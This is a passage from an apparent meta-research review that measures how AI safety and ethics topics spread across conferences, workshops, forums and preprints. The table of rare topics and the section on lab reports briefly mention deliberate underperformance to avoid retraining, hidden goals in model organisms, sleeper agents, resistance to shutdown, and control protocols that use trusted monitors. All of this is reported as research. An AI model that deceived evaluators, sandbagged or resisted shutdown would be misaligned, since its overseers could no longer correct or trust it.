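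| Invented paper | Likely category in Silva and Oduro's data |
|---|---|
| Training a chatbot to weigh promises against other duties | Alignment training (safety) |
| Arguing that AI systems should respect people's autonomy | Normative and philosophical foundations (ethics) |
| Testing whether a model's moral judgements match people's | Harm and trustworthiness evaluations (safety), or general machine learning |
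| Teaching simulated villages to share water | General machine learning |

The number of papers in these categories is a poor measure of the size of machine ethics as a field. The 313 papers on normative and philosophical foundations probably include many whose authors built and tested nothing, and the 398 on alignment training include a lot of RLHF research.

Researchers also use other names for the topic. Hendrycks and Woodside called machine ethics an alternative formulation of alignment. They reported the objection that linking alignment with ethics would intimidate technical researchers, which would be a reason to leave the word "ethics" out of an abstract. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) puts machine ethics under "trustworthiness".

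### What the reviews found

Direct evidence comes from literature reviews, because the reviewers read the papers instead of relying on conference categories. Machine ethics is older than the safety agendas and had its own workshop at AAAI in 2006. For *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases for attempts to build ethical systems. The search returned 706 results, including duplicates, and the final review covered 49 papers.

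In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) searched for studies in which agents learn ethical behaviour by trial and error. They kept 48 of 605 search results, although their introduction gives the number as 62. Output rose from 2020 and peaked in 2023, the last full year they covered. They still described machine ethics as "not a very large area of research".

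Even among the 48 papers, Vishwanath and colleagues often found it hard to tell the experiments from ordinary work on safe exploration or learning preferences. In one experiment, a robot chef learned which meals its owner liked. Two others used a "vegan" version of Pac-Man in which eating the ghosts was wrong. Few teams shared a test environment, so researchers usually compared their agent with one that had no ethics, which makes it hard to tell which method works best.

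Language-processing researchers have written more about morality, but mostly about the morality of people. *Values, Ethics, Morals?* (Vida, Simon and Lauscher, 2023) reviewed 92 papers, the earliest from 2006. The number of papers per year peaked at 27 in 2022, just before the review's search. The largest group, 24 papers, predicted moral values from text, for example whether a post appeals to loyalty. Only 19 mainly concerned systems that give moral advice, make moral judgements or decisions, or match people's moral values. Two thirds of the papers did not define the moral terms they used, so a keyword search for "moral" would be a poor way to count papers on machine ethics.

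### Moral tests for language models

The best yearly figures cover tests of language models. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, found 69 papers and preprints that evaluate the moral competence of these models:

| Year | Papers |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 |
| 2021 | 3 |
| 2022 | 4 |
| 2023 | 14 |
| 2024 | 34 |
| 2025 (searches ended in July) | 12 |

Snoswell and colleagues estimate that the number of papers on moral testing of language models doubles about every 14 months. The number rose 17-fold from 2020 to 2024, but finding one more paper from 2020 would have reduced the increase to 11-fold. Research on language models as a whole grew almost tenfold from 2019 to 2024, by ETO's count, so moral testing may have grown only a little faster than the field.

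Outsiders wrote most of the leading tests of moral reasoning. *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) compares nine benchmarks, and Hendrycks is the first author of only one, ETHICS, a dataset of scenarios for testing whether models can predict moral judgements.

The founders are more prominent in research on how models act. Snoswell and colleagues found that 66 of the 69 studies used fixed scenarios and only two had models make moral choices in an interactive environment. Hendrycks led one of those two and co-wrote the other, MACHIAVELLI, which measures how far agents give up ethical behaviour to earn more reward. Outsiders have therefore mostly adopted the problem of judging a situation correctly, with much less sign that they have adopted the 2021 agenda's separate problem of translating values into action.

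Fixed scenarios also make moral judgments easier. Snoswell and colleagues object that nearly all tests give the model the morally relevant facts. A test question might describe a nurse who is tempted to hide a medication error, whereas an AI assistant in a hospital would first have to find the error among pages of routine notes.

Kierans and colleagues have a different objection. They distinguish two tasks that researchers often confuse:

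- **Matching values** means predicting *P*(*j* | *q*, *π*), the probability that a person from population *π* would give judgement *j* on question *q*.
- **Applying norms** means reaching a judgement on *q* with a justification that follows from a moral theory *T* and the relevant facts.

Kierans and colleagues found that most tests measure whether a model's values match those of humans. This is closer to opinion research than to the moral reasoning Hendrycks and Woodside had in mind when they proposed modelling ethical theories. For example, a model might correctly predict that most people would condemn a surgeon who kills one patient to save five, but fail to explain what a utilitarian or a follower of Kant would conclude and why.

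Some newer tests do examine reasoning. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) presents a test from Scale Labs. According to *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), the test scores models against 23,018 expert-written criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Kierans and colleagues warn that its correction for long answers can favour models that meet the criteria while showing little of their reasoning.

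The evidence for the influence of ETHICS itself is only indirect. Recent papers such as *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) still cite it alongside newer tests, which shows that researchers know about it but not how many use it. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) describes the "Moral Scenarios" part of MMLU, a general test that Hendrycks also led, as widely adopted. However, anyone who runs all of MMLU uses those questions along with questions on dozens of other subjects, so their wide adoption is weak evidence of interest in machine ethics. ETHICS also appeared as a preprint in 2020, before the 2021 agenda, so some of its users did not need the agenda to find it.

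### Whose values?

Some alignment researchers now treat moral disagreement as something a model should represent. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works on this and neighbouring topics. They distinguish three aims, which a question about banning phones in schools can illustrate:

- **Overton pluralism** means covering the range of views that people hold. The model sets out the cases for a full ban, a partial ban and no ban.
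- **Steerable pluralism** means faithfully following a given perspective. Asked to answer as a teacher worried about concentration, the model does so without caricature.
- **Distributional pluralism** means matching how common each view is. If 60% of parents favour a ban, the model gives that answer about 60% of the time.

Only 29 of the works named both an aim and a group of people whose views would determine success. Some were counted more than once, so there are 18 entries for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable pluralism and four for Overton pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani stress that their collection is not a census, so these numbers are a poor measure of the topic's size.

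Matching overall opinion can also hide errors about particular groups. Suppose 80% of parents and 20% of pupils support a ban, and the two groups are the same size. A model that predicted 20% for parents and 80% for pupils would still get the overall figure of 50% right.

Pluralistic alignment is relevant to the agenda's problem of value learning, but it does not address value clarification, which Hendrycks and Woodside knew of nobody working on in 2022. For example, accurately modeling how opinion divides on distributing scarce vaccines does not help anyone decide who should get them first.

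### Fairness and privacy became established

Fairness and privacy were not among the five problems in the 2016 agenda, so growth in research on them is not evidence that researchers adopted that agenda. Silva and Oduro trace AI ethics to studies of systems already in use, such as face-analysis software and a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care.

*On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research* (2018) searched paper titles from six leading AI and robotics conferences going back to 1981, and suggested that such conferences might need dedicated ethics tracks. Vida and colleagues noted that by 2023 many leading language-processing conferences had such a track.

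Silva and Oduro's 4,226 ethics papers from 2020–2025 cover these subjects:

| Subject | Papers | Share of ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and discrimination | 1,778 | 42.1% |
| Privacy and surveillance | 976 | 23.1% |
| Information, society and values | 723 | 17.1% |
| Accountability and transparency | 194 | 4.6% |
| Participation and power | 194 | 4.6% |
| Governance and law | 183 | 4.3% |
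| Auditing | 178 | 4.2% |

About half of the fairness papers (883) concern how systems allocate things such as loans and jobs. Another 690 deal with stereotypes and other social bias, and 205 cover systems that work worse for some groups, such as speech recognition that fails on certain accents. The 313 papers on normative and philosophical foundations belong to the third row of the table, along with work on copyright and misinformation.

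The reviews by Tolmeijer, Vida, Vishwanath and Snoswell and their colleagues cover at most 258 papers between them, fewer if they overlap. Silva and Oduro found almost seven times as many fairness papers at ten conferences in six years. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the reviewers chose papers by hand under narrow criteria. But the reviews draw on many more venues and a longer period, so fairness is very probably the much larger topic.

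Ethics papers made up roughly 5% to 7% of accepted papers every year, even though safety overtook ethics in 2025. The share of ethics papers on fairness stayed near 40%, and the share on privacy stayed near 22%.

Two thirds of the ethics papers appeared at machine learning and language-processing conferences. The share at the three specialist ethics conferences fell from 40% in 2020–2022 to 32% in 2023–2025, so researchers on these topics did not move to separate venues.

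The mix of ethics topics depends heavily on the venue. At NeurIPS and ICML, almost half of the ethics papers concern privacy. FAccT and AIES publish more on governance, participation and accountability, which are rare at machine learning conferences. One likely reason is that privacy questions can often be stated as mathematical problems, such as how much accuracy a model loses when its training data are protected. A study of how tenants challenge an automated eviction decision is harder to present that way.

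### Research on race

Silva and Oduro's main interest was racial harm, especially harm to Black people. They classed a paper as race-focused if its abstract treated race as a central or substantial topic, and found 254 such papers. The three ethics conferences published 55% of them:

| Conferences | Race-focused papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics (FAccT, AIES, EAAMO) | 139 | 8.1% |
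| Language processing (ACL, EMNLP, NAACL) | 85 | 0.6% |
| Machine learning and general AI (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI) | 30 | 0.06% |

Race-focused ethics papers increased from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025 but stayed at 5% to 7% of ethics research. Their share of all accepted papers rose from about 0.2% to 0.3%, far more slowly than that of safety research.

Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and six of those mention it only as an attribute in a dataset. No safety paper names Black or African-diaspora communities, while 77 ethics papers do. None of the 91 safety papers on harm and trustworthiness evaluations treats race as a substantial topic, although that category explicitly covers biased output.

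Silva and Oduro interpret these results using the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought treats white, wealthy "Man" as if he represented all humanity. In their view, AI safety inherits this assumption, so whether a harm counts as a catastrophe or as bias depends on who suffers it rather than how severe it is. They point out that most AI companies' safety frameworks have no threshold for racial discrimination. They also cite studies in which toxicity filters and alignment training harmed speakers of African American English. Those studies presented the harm as an ethics problem, even though safety measures had caused it.

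Silva and Oduro concede that the classification of race research as ethics is "partly true by construction", because their rules assign most work on social bias in language models to the ethics class. They therefore rely on three other measures: how often safety papers mention race, which words abstracts use for racial harm, and where the papers appear.

These measures depend to different degrees on how safety is defined. The rules determine which papers are in the safety class, so they also affect how many safety papers mention race. Only 3 of the 254 abstracts describe racial harm in safety terms, but the model that labelled them had already been given each paper's class, which may have influenced the result. The venue figures are the strongest evidence because they do not depend on whether a paper is classed as safety or ethics, but they omit race-focused papers that the screening stage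 put under reliability or general machine learning.

Safety papers also rarely mention harm to any group of people. Only 246 do. If those papers mentioned race as often as ethics papers do (about 10% of the time), there would be about 26 mentions instead of eight. Most of the gap between the two fields therefore exists because safety abstracts rarely mention people at all, which Silva and Oduro would count as part of the problem.

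A division of labour could produce a similar pattern even if no one judged racial harm to be less serious. Roytburg and Miller found that safety and ethics researchers mostly write papers within their own communities, and someone studying racial bias has good reason to submit to FAccT, where reviewers know the subject. Reading full papers would give a fairer picture of safety research, because an abstract may omit a test for racial bias that appears later in the paper.

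## Workshops, specialist venues and topics rare at the main conferences

Researchers have often discussed a topic for years in preprints, forum posts and workshops before NeurIPS or ICML accepts the first few papers on it. A topic with only two or three papers at the main conferences may be neglected, but it may also be new or have most of its readers elsewhere.

### From preprint to conference paper

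New topics often go through four stages:

1. **Preprints:** researchers put papers online without review, sometimes within days of finishing them.
2. **A workshop:** organisers run a meeting of a day or two alongside a conference, with their own call for papers and their own reviewers.
3. **A subject area:** the conference adds the topic to the list from which authors choose when they submit a paper. This makes it easier to find reviewers who know the subject.
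4. **Regular papers:** the conference accepts work on the topic every year.

Interpretability in language processing followed roughly this order, with early research from about 2016, a workshop from 2018 and 90 papers at ACL and EMNLP in 2020. But early meetings do not always lead to the later stages. Machine ethics researchers were already holding meetings about a decade before the 2016 agenda, yet the field was still small in 2024.

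Workshops also differ in what happens to their papers. In its *Call for Papers*, the 2025 SafeAI workshop at UAI, a conference on uncertainty in AI, invited two-page abstracts of early work as well as full papers. The workshop had no formal proceedings, so authors could present a draft, collect comments and then submit the work to a conference.

The older safety workshops at the general AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI do publish proceedings. Conferences generally refuse work that has already appeared in proceedings, so a paper at one of these workshops is more likely to be a project's final publication than an early version of a NeurIPS paper. The workshop organisers at IJCAI have also invited authors to submit papers that the main conference rejected.

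### Two long-running safety workshops

The AAAI workshop, SafeAI, began in January 2019, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge was one of its organisers. CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) gives the workshop's purpose as embedding safety in the wider field and providing a place to publish. Many of the same people organise the IJCAI workshop, AISafety.

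| Workshop | Submissions | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAI 2019 | Not given | 22 |
| SafeAI 2021 | 44 | 25 |
| SafeAI 2023 | 48 | 28 |
| AISafety 2024 | 11 | 8 |

The 2023 figures come from *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023) and include 11 posters. The 2021 figure includes 11 posters and a talk. SafeAI received only 9% more submissions in 2023 than in 2021, while the number of main-conference safety papers in the tracker more than tripled, from 31 to 101.

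AISafety was even smaller. *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports 11 submissions in the same year that safety papers at the main conferences increased almost fourfold. A single weak year could have local causes, such as the cost of travelling to Jeju in South Korea or competition from other workshops. The format had also changed since 2023, when the organisers combined AISafety with a workshop on safe reinforcement learning and ran it over two days, according to *The IJCAI-23 Joint Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Pedroza, Chen and colleagues, 2023).

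The programmes suggest another reason why these workshops did not share in the boom. Judging by their titles, 11 of the 28 papers at SafeAI 2023 dealt with attacks, poisoned data or robustness, six with uncertainty or unfamiliar data, and two with reward learning. Most of the others concerned safety engineering, such as how to argue that a medical device with a learning component is safe. The eight papers at AISafety 2024 were on similar topics, including noisy labels and hardware errors. None of the 36 titles mentions scheming, AI control or any other topic that is rare at the main conferences.

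The reviewers for SafeAI 2023 included people from Airbus, NASA and BMW as well as universities. This community has to show that cars, trains and aircraft are safe, and it had less reason than others to switch to studying chatbots. The workshops are therefore good evidence that engineers outside machine learning took up robustness and anomaly detection, but poor evidence about newer topics. SafeAI 2023 did, however, hold a panel on artificial general intelligence and alignment with the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

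### FAccT, AIES and newer venues

The specialist ethics conferences grew much faster than the two workshops. Silva and Oduro give the number of papers at each conference:

| Conference | 2020 | 2022 | 2025 | Growth, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT | 70 | 174 | 206 | 2.9-fold |
| AIES | 68 | 105 | 238 | 3.5-fold |
| NeurIPS | 1,898 | 2,671 | 5,286 | 2.8-fold |
| ICML | 1,084 | 1,233 | 3,330 | 3.1-fold |
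| ICLR | 687 | 1,094 | 3,703 | 5.4-fold |
| AAAI | 1,610 | 1,369 | 3,182 | 2.0-fold |

FAccT and AIES together grew 3.2-fold, slightly less than NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR together (3.4-fold). The result depends on the starting year, because FAccT more than doubled in size in 2022 and then shrank for a year. From 2022 to 2025 it grew by 18%, while the three main conferences grew almost 2.5-fold. AIES grew mostly after 2023, when it had just 97 papers. These numbers also depend on how many papers the organisers accept, so they are an imperfect measure of interest.

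Safety papers made up a similar share of the papers at the three ethics conferences (FAccT, AIES and the smaller EAAMO) and at the seven machine learning and language-processing conferences. From 2020 to 2025 the shares were 3.7% and 3.1%, and in 2025 alone they were 5.9% and 6.4%. The ethics conferences are small and published only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers, so Silva and Oduro are right in absolute terms that safety research "barely enters" them.

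Two newer venues are missing from both 2026 counts. One is the Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), an obvious place for research on attacks and privacy. Roytburg and Miller treat it as a specialist venue alongside FAccT and AIES. Leaving it out probably lowers the counts for robustness more than those for alignment training.

The other venue is the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which is meant for both safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller's own study appeared as a preprint in 2025 and then in the second volume of the IASEAI proceedings in July 2026. Silva and Oduro's reference list places it on pages 650 to 663. If the papers before it were about as long, the volume contained at least 45 papers, more than half as many as FAccT published in 2020.

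### Seven topics with few conference papers

Seven of the rarest topics in the two 2026 counts are listed below, each with an invented example of a paper.

| Topic | What a paper might do | Tracker | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Measure how far a model gets in breaking into a simulated bank | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | Test whether a model fails an exam on purpose after learning that a high score would lead to retraining | 34 | 14 |
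| Agent foundations | Prove when a program can safely rely on a successor that it wrote itself | 27 | 37 |
| AI control | Have a weaker, trusted model check code from a stronger model that might be sabotaging it | 9 | 2 |
| Model organisms | Train a model to favour one company's products secretly, then see whether auditors notice | 5 | 3 |
| Biorisk | Test whether removing some training data stops a model from helping to make a virus more dangerous | 3 | 1 |
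| AI welfare | Examine whether a model's reports of distress are evidence of feelings | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **135** | **69** |

The seven topics make up 5.8% of safety papers in the tracker and 3.2% in Silva and Oduro's data. They account for about one in 400 of all accepted papers by the tracker's count and one in 1,000 by Silva and Oduro's.

Silva and Oduro found only 28 papers on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biorisk combined. They see a contradiction, because warnings about catastrophe are central to the public case for AI safety. The contrast is real, but 28 is probably too low a count of research on catastrophic risk. Each paper counts only under its main heading, and work on alignment training or interpretability can also be motivated by such risks. Work on model organisms is especially easy to undercount because researchers often build them for another purpose.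 If researchers hide a goal in a model to test a new interpretability method, the paper may well count as interpretability.

The tracker has more papers on six of the seven topics, although it covers fewer venues. One reason is that it includes ICLR and ICML from 2026, which supplied 43% of its safety papers. An extra year makes a large difference to the counts for young topics such as scheming and dangerous capabilities, where the tracker's developers found that work started from almost nothing.

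*A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a timeline of 323 events in the field's history, lists model organisms as the youngest research direction. The earliest example it gives is *Sleeper Agents*, from January 2024. In March 2025, Anthropic published an exercise in which auditors had to uncover a goal that others had hidden in a model. AI control is slightly older. Redwood Research, which started in 2021, had a formal agenda for it by 2023.

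The founding papers on adversarial examples date from 2014 and 2015, but rapid growth began only around 2017. If research on control and model organisms developed at the same speed, a low count up to 2025 would be normal, and the 2026 and 2027 conferences should have many more papers on these topics. A few more years with only a handful of papers would be much stronger evidence that other researchers were not interested.

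### Agent foundations: a falling share without falling output

Agent foundations is older than most of the field, so newness does not explain its low count. It uses mathematics and decision theory to study idealised agents, usually without reference to any particular kind of AI system. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned to this work in 2013, three years before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared.

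In Silva and Oduro's data, the topic's share of safety papers fell from 17.6% of 34 in 2020 to 0.6% of 1,282 in 2025, although the number of papers on it rose from six to about eight. There were 37 such papers over all six years, which leaves about 23 for 2021–2024, or just under six a year, so there was no large rise and fall in between.

The number of agent foundations papers held steady between 2020 and 2025, while the total number of papers at the ten venues almost tripled. The topic would have needed 17 papers in 2025 to keep its share of all papers, and 226 to keep its share of safety papers. It therefore failed to attract new authors at the rate of machine learning as a whole, but the much larger fall in its share of safety research mostly reflects the growth of other safety topics.

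Agent foundations fared less well outside the conferences. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists few events in the topic after 2021, and the last is MIRI's decision in 2024 to move from technical research to communications and policy. The count partly reflects what the compiler looked for, but the loss of the topic's oldest organisation matters in such a small field.

### The Alignment Forum

This kind of theory has always appeared mainly outside conference papers, much of it on the Alignment Forum, a curated website where researchers post and discuss articles, many of them short. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) collected writing on alignment from many sources up to early 2022, including 2,138 forum posts, 707 arXiv preprints and 1,326 articles from blogs and personal websites. Output on the forum and arXiv had grown from fewer than 20 articles a year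 in 2017 to more than 400.

Kirchner and colleagues then grouped the forum posts and preprints by content. A language model converted each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that similar texts had similar numbers. The k-means algorithm divided the articles into five groups by repeatedly adjusting five central points and assigning each article to the nearest one. The researchers looked at who had written the most articles in each group, chose a name for it, and checked the name against the group's most common words.

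The last column below adds up the articles by each group's five most prolific authors. This sum is an upper limit on the number of distinct articles, because an article that two of them wrote together counts twice.

| Group | Articles | Where most articles tended to appear | Share by the top five authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Forum | Up to 45% |
| Value alignment | 670 | Forum | Up to 25% |
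| Tool alignment (such as language models) | 593 | arXiv | Up to 13% |
| Agent alignment (such as reinforcement learning) | 567 | arXiv | Up to 29% |
| AI governance | 383 | Forum | Up to 18% |

Alignment foundations, the nearest match to agent foundations, was the largest group, with 988 articles compared with 37 conference papers in Silva and Oduro's data. The article count overstates the topic's output, since a forum post can be a page of notes and needs no formal peer review. Even so, counting only conference papers would miss most of what the topic's researchers wrote.

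Foundations had the most articles of the five topics but, judged by authorship, was probably the least adopted. Five authors may have written up to 45% of its articles, and one of them, Stuart Armstrong, had 154. In tool alignment, the top five authors wrote at most 13%.

Publishing on a forum may have kept outsiders away. Kirchner and colleagues thought alignment researchers' preference for speed had left their work scattered and hard for newcomers to navigate. A machine learning researcher who follows NeurIPS would not come across a forum post by chance, and would get little professional credit for writing one. But a lack of interest from outsiders could also have led alignment researchers to publish on forums. If reviewers at the main conferences saw no use for a theory of ideal agents, researchers developing one had little reason to write for them.

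Preprints may have outnumbered forum posts across alignment research as a whole. Kirchner and colleagues noticed that the number of preprints in their dataset fell sharply after 2019, probably because they had started from a collection compiled in 2020. They trained a classifier to recognise alignment preprints and ran it on arXiv's artificial intelligence section, which added 4,621. With these included, preprints outnumbered forum posts by about five to two and grew just as quickly.

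That correction is uncertain. In a test, the classifier had to distinguish alignment preprints from other papers those preprints cited. Given one of each, it would score the alignment preprint higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the added preprints may therefore have had little to do with alignment.

### Newer preprints and laboratory reports

Preprints have since become much more numerous. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 7,672 preprints that used safety-related phrases from 2021 to 2025. Silva and Oduro found 2,148 safety papers at their ten venues in the same years, or one for every 3.6 preprints. The two sources define safety differently, and some of the 2025 preprints will have reached a conference in 2026, but the gap is large enough that a topic could have many preprints but few papers accepted at these venues.

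Preprints are also harder to count. Roytburg and Miller left them out partly because they are unreviewed and may misrepresent what the research community accepts, and partly because authors often upload a paper while a conference is considering it, so it could be counted twice. Rare topics are also hard to search for. "AI control" matches papers on using AI to control machinery, and *A Genealogy of AI Safety* warns that this phrase and "dangerous capabilities" add noise. Searches for "agent foundations" miss relevant work. They find almost nothing before 2024 because researchers did the work for years without using the name in their abstracts.

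A hand-compiled list avoids some of these errors. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* organises about 800 links by research agenda. Its reviewers went through a year of alignment preprints, Alignment Forum posts and Twitter discussion to compile them. *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*, a page on the review's website, lists 22 papers on control and 17 on monitoring a model's written reasoning. The three main conferences accepted only nine control papers from 2019 to 2026, so most of this research must have appeared elsewhere or not yet reached a conference. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and their definition of control may be broader than the tracker's.

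The review also lists what the leading AI companies published. Judging by the titles, at least four of Google DeepMind's 14 entries concern deception, resistance to being shut down, or dangerous abilities such as stealth and hacking. In the tracker, scheming, dangerous capabilities and control together make up about 4% of safety papers. The DeepMind sample is small, and the reviewers who chose it were interested in such topics, but the difference is large enough to suggest that company researchers give these subjects more attention than authors at the main conferences do.

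Companies publish some of their results only in their own reports. According to the review, a large part of OpenAI's public safety work is now in its system cards, documents of about 60 pages that accompany new models. Such reports suit dangerous-capability evaluations because the results soon go out of date, sometimes before a conference could review a paper on them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated network attack with 32 steps, which the UK AI Security Institute announced in its own report. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same 17 days later.

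Such reports make it hard to call dangerous-capability evaluation neglected, but they are weak evidence that the machine learning community has adopted it, because the institutes and companies that write them have special access to new models and a direct interest in testing them. The 55 papers in the tracker are better evidence that the topic is starting to spread, although some also have company authors.

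Biorisk and AI welfare are harder to judge. Researchers who find that a model can help with a dangerous virus have good reason to keep the details private, so the count would probably be low even if many people worked on the problem. Research on AI welfare is partly philosophical and may appear in philosophy journals, which neither conference count includes. The *Shallow review* lists a model welfare team at Anthropic, so at least one large company works on the subject, but the reviewers deliberately left out AI rights. Neither count has more than three papers on either topic, so one more paper could change the apparent trend.

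## Who writes and funds the papers, and what might explain the uneven adoption

Most safety papers at the main conferences now come from authors with no visible tie to a safety organisation or funder. This is the most direct evidence that much of the adoption came from outsiders, but it doesn't explain why they took up some topics and not others.

### Links to safety organisations

The tracker's developers searched the full text of safety papers for such ties. They listed safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and looked for the names on each paper's first page and in its acknowledgements. A language model then classified each match as an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement of funding or help, or just a mention. For example, a paper whose authors thank a safety fellowship for finding them a mentor counts as having a tie, but a paper that only reports experiments on one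 of Anthropic's models does not.

In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link (56%). In 2026, 150 of 954 did (16%), not counting another 45 papers that the developers could not retrieve. The number of papers with a link grew 30-fold, but their share fell because the number without one grew faster, from 4 to 804.

Nine papers are a weak starting point, but the overall totals show the same pattern. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers the developers retrieved for 2019–2026 had a link. Without 2026, the figure is around 450 of 1,350, or a third, which is twice the share for 2026.

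The counts of links are lower bounds, because the search could not find organisations missing from the list or credits deep in an appendix. The developers estimate that it missed about 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%. If the share had stayed at 56%, about 530 of the 2026 papers would have a link, and the search would have missed more than two thirds of them.

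A greater uncertainty is whether a link reliably identifies insiders. A professor who has studied alignment for ten years counts as an outsider if their university is not on the list. A robotics group that turned to safety because of a grant counts as linked, although it is a clear case of adoption.

No single organisation dominates. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, led the most papers (48), followed by the Montreal institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). The order means little, because the developers used a looser standard for counting programmes and institutes as leaders than for counting companies. Google DeepMind has at least one author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

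### A few companies receive most of the citations

Citations are much more concentrated than authorship. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, all with authors from five companies or six US universities, and classed 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. It divided each paper and its citations equally among the authors, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company received half a paper and half of the citations.

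The published totals cover all generative AI research, not just safety:

| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six universities together | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |

In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations than any of the universities. The companies had little lead in the number of papers, although Google DeepMind published more than any one university. Strauss and colleagues counted 795 safety papers from the universities and 383 from the companies before dividing credit for shared papers.

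The data omit the main paper on InstructGPT, which had about 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors. Including it would raise OpenAI's citation total for all generative AI research by almost three quarters, so the real concentration is probably greater. The study also covers only 11 institutions, so it cannot show what share of all safety research the companies produce.

Strauss and colleagues see the citations as a sign that a few companies set the research agenda. However, widespread adoption would produce the same pattern, because when hundreds of outside researchers start working on RLHF, most of them will cite the company papers that established it.

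Strauss and colleagues blame the companies' choice of topics on commercial incentives and ideas about existential risk. Only 4% of company papers dealt with areas such as medical use, misinformation, persuasion or copyright. But only 6% of university papers did, so commercial pressure on company researchers can explain at most a small part of the neglect of these areas.

### Safety and ethics researchers as two camps

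Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* examines who writes papers with whom, starting from 6,442 papers on safety or ethics by 20,690 authors. They kept the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers and built a network linking those who had written a paper together. They assigned authors to the safety or ethics camp according to how many keywords from each field their papers contained.

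The study found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp, either safety or ethics. Its separate figures for the two camps imply that, of every 1,000 collaborations, about 469 were between safety researchers, 362 between ethics researchers and 169 between the camps. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp, only about half would have been within one camp.

Some of this separation follows from the method. Co-authors share at least one paper, and that paper's keywords help determine which camp each person is assigned to. Two people who wrote all their papers together would always be assigned to the same camp. A fairer test would classify each pair of co-authors using only the papers they wrote separately.

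More than half of the 4,564 authors (2,328) had used keywords from both lists. The published percentages are consistent only if every collaboration was between two safety researchers, two ethics researchers or one of each. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have left the mixed authors out of this calculation or classified each as a safety or ethics researcher. Leaving them out would exaggerate the divide, because they are the people most likely to collaborate across it.

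### Do a few authors hold the camps together?

Roytburg and Miller also looked at the shortest co-authorship paths between safety and ethics researchers. If Ana has written a paper with Ben and Ben has written one with Chloe, but Ana and Chloe haven't written one together, the shortest path from Ana to Chloe goes through Ben. The 1% of authors with the most connections, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of these paths.

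In almost any network, many of the paths pass through a small group of well-connected people, so Roytburg and Miller compared their result with two kinds of randomised network. One kept all the collaborations but shuffled the safety and ethics labels among authors. The other kept each author's number of connections but changed whom the author was connected to.

| Share of paths between the camps | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired connections |
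|---|---|---|---|
| Through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Through the top 5%, after removing 200 leading authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

With shuffled labels, the top 1% of authors still carried 52.9% of the paths between two arbitrary groups. The actual division into safety and ethics therefore added only about five percentage points. A few authors do connect much of the network, but they would be almost as important to any other division of the same people.

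Roytburg and Miller conclude that links between the camps are unusually fragile, and that removing the best-connected authors damages them far more than it would in a random network. Their figures do not support that comparison. After they removed 200 authors, the share of paths through the top 5% fell by 37 percentage points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired connections.

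The evidence on distance is also mixed. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. But the share was slightly lower still for pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0%.

The two camps seem partly separate, but the founders of safety research and newcomers to it belong to the same camp, so the network cannot show whether outsiders adopted a topic.

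### Topics that are easy to score

Four explanations might account for the uneven adoption of safety topics. Researchers may prefer problems that are easy to measure, or problems whose solutions also make models more capable. Funding and the spread of chatbots may also have drawn researchers to certain topics. All four explanations may be partly true, and narrower causes may have helped particular topics. Toner and Acharya, for example, conjecture that European data protection law encouraged interpretability research.

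Measurement is a plausible explanation because standard tests make a topic easier for newcomers to join. Silva and Oduro recorded the methods and evidence in each abstract:

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
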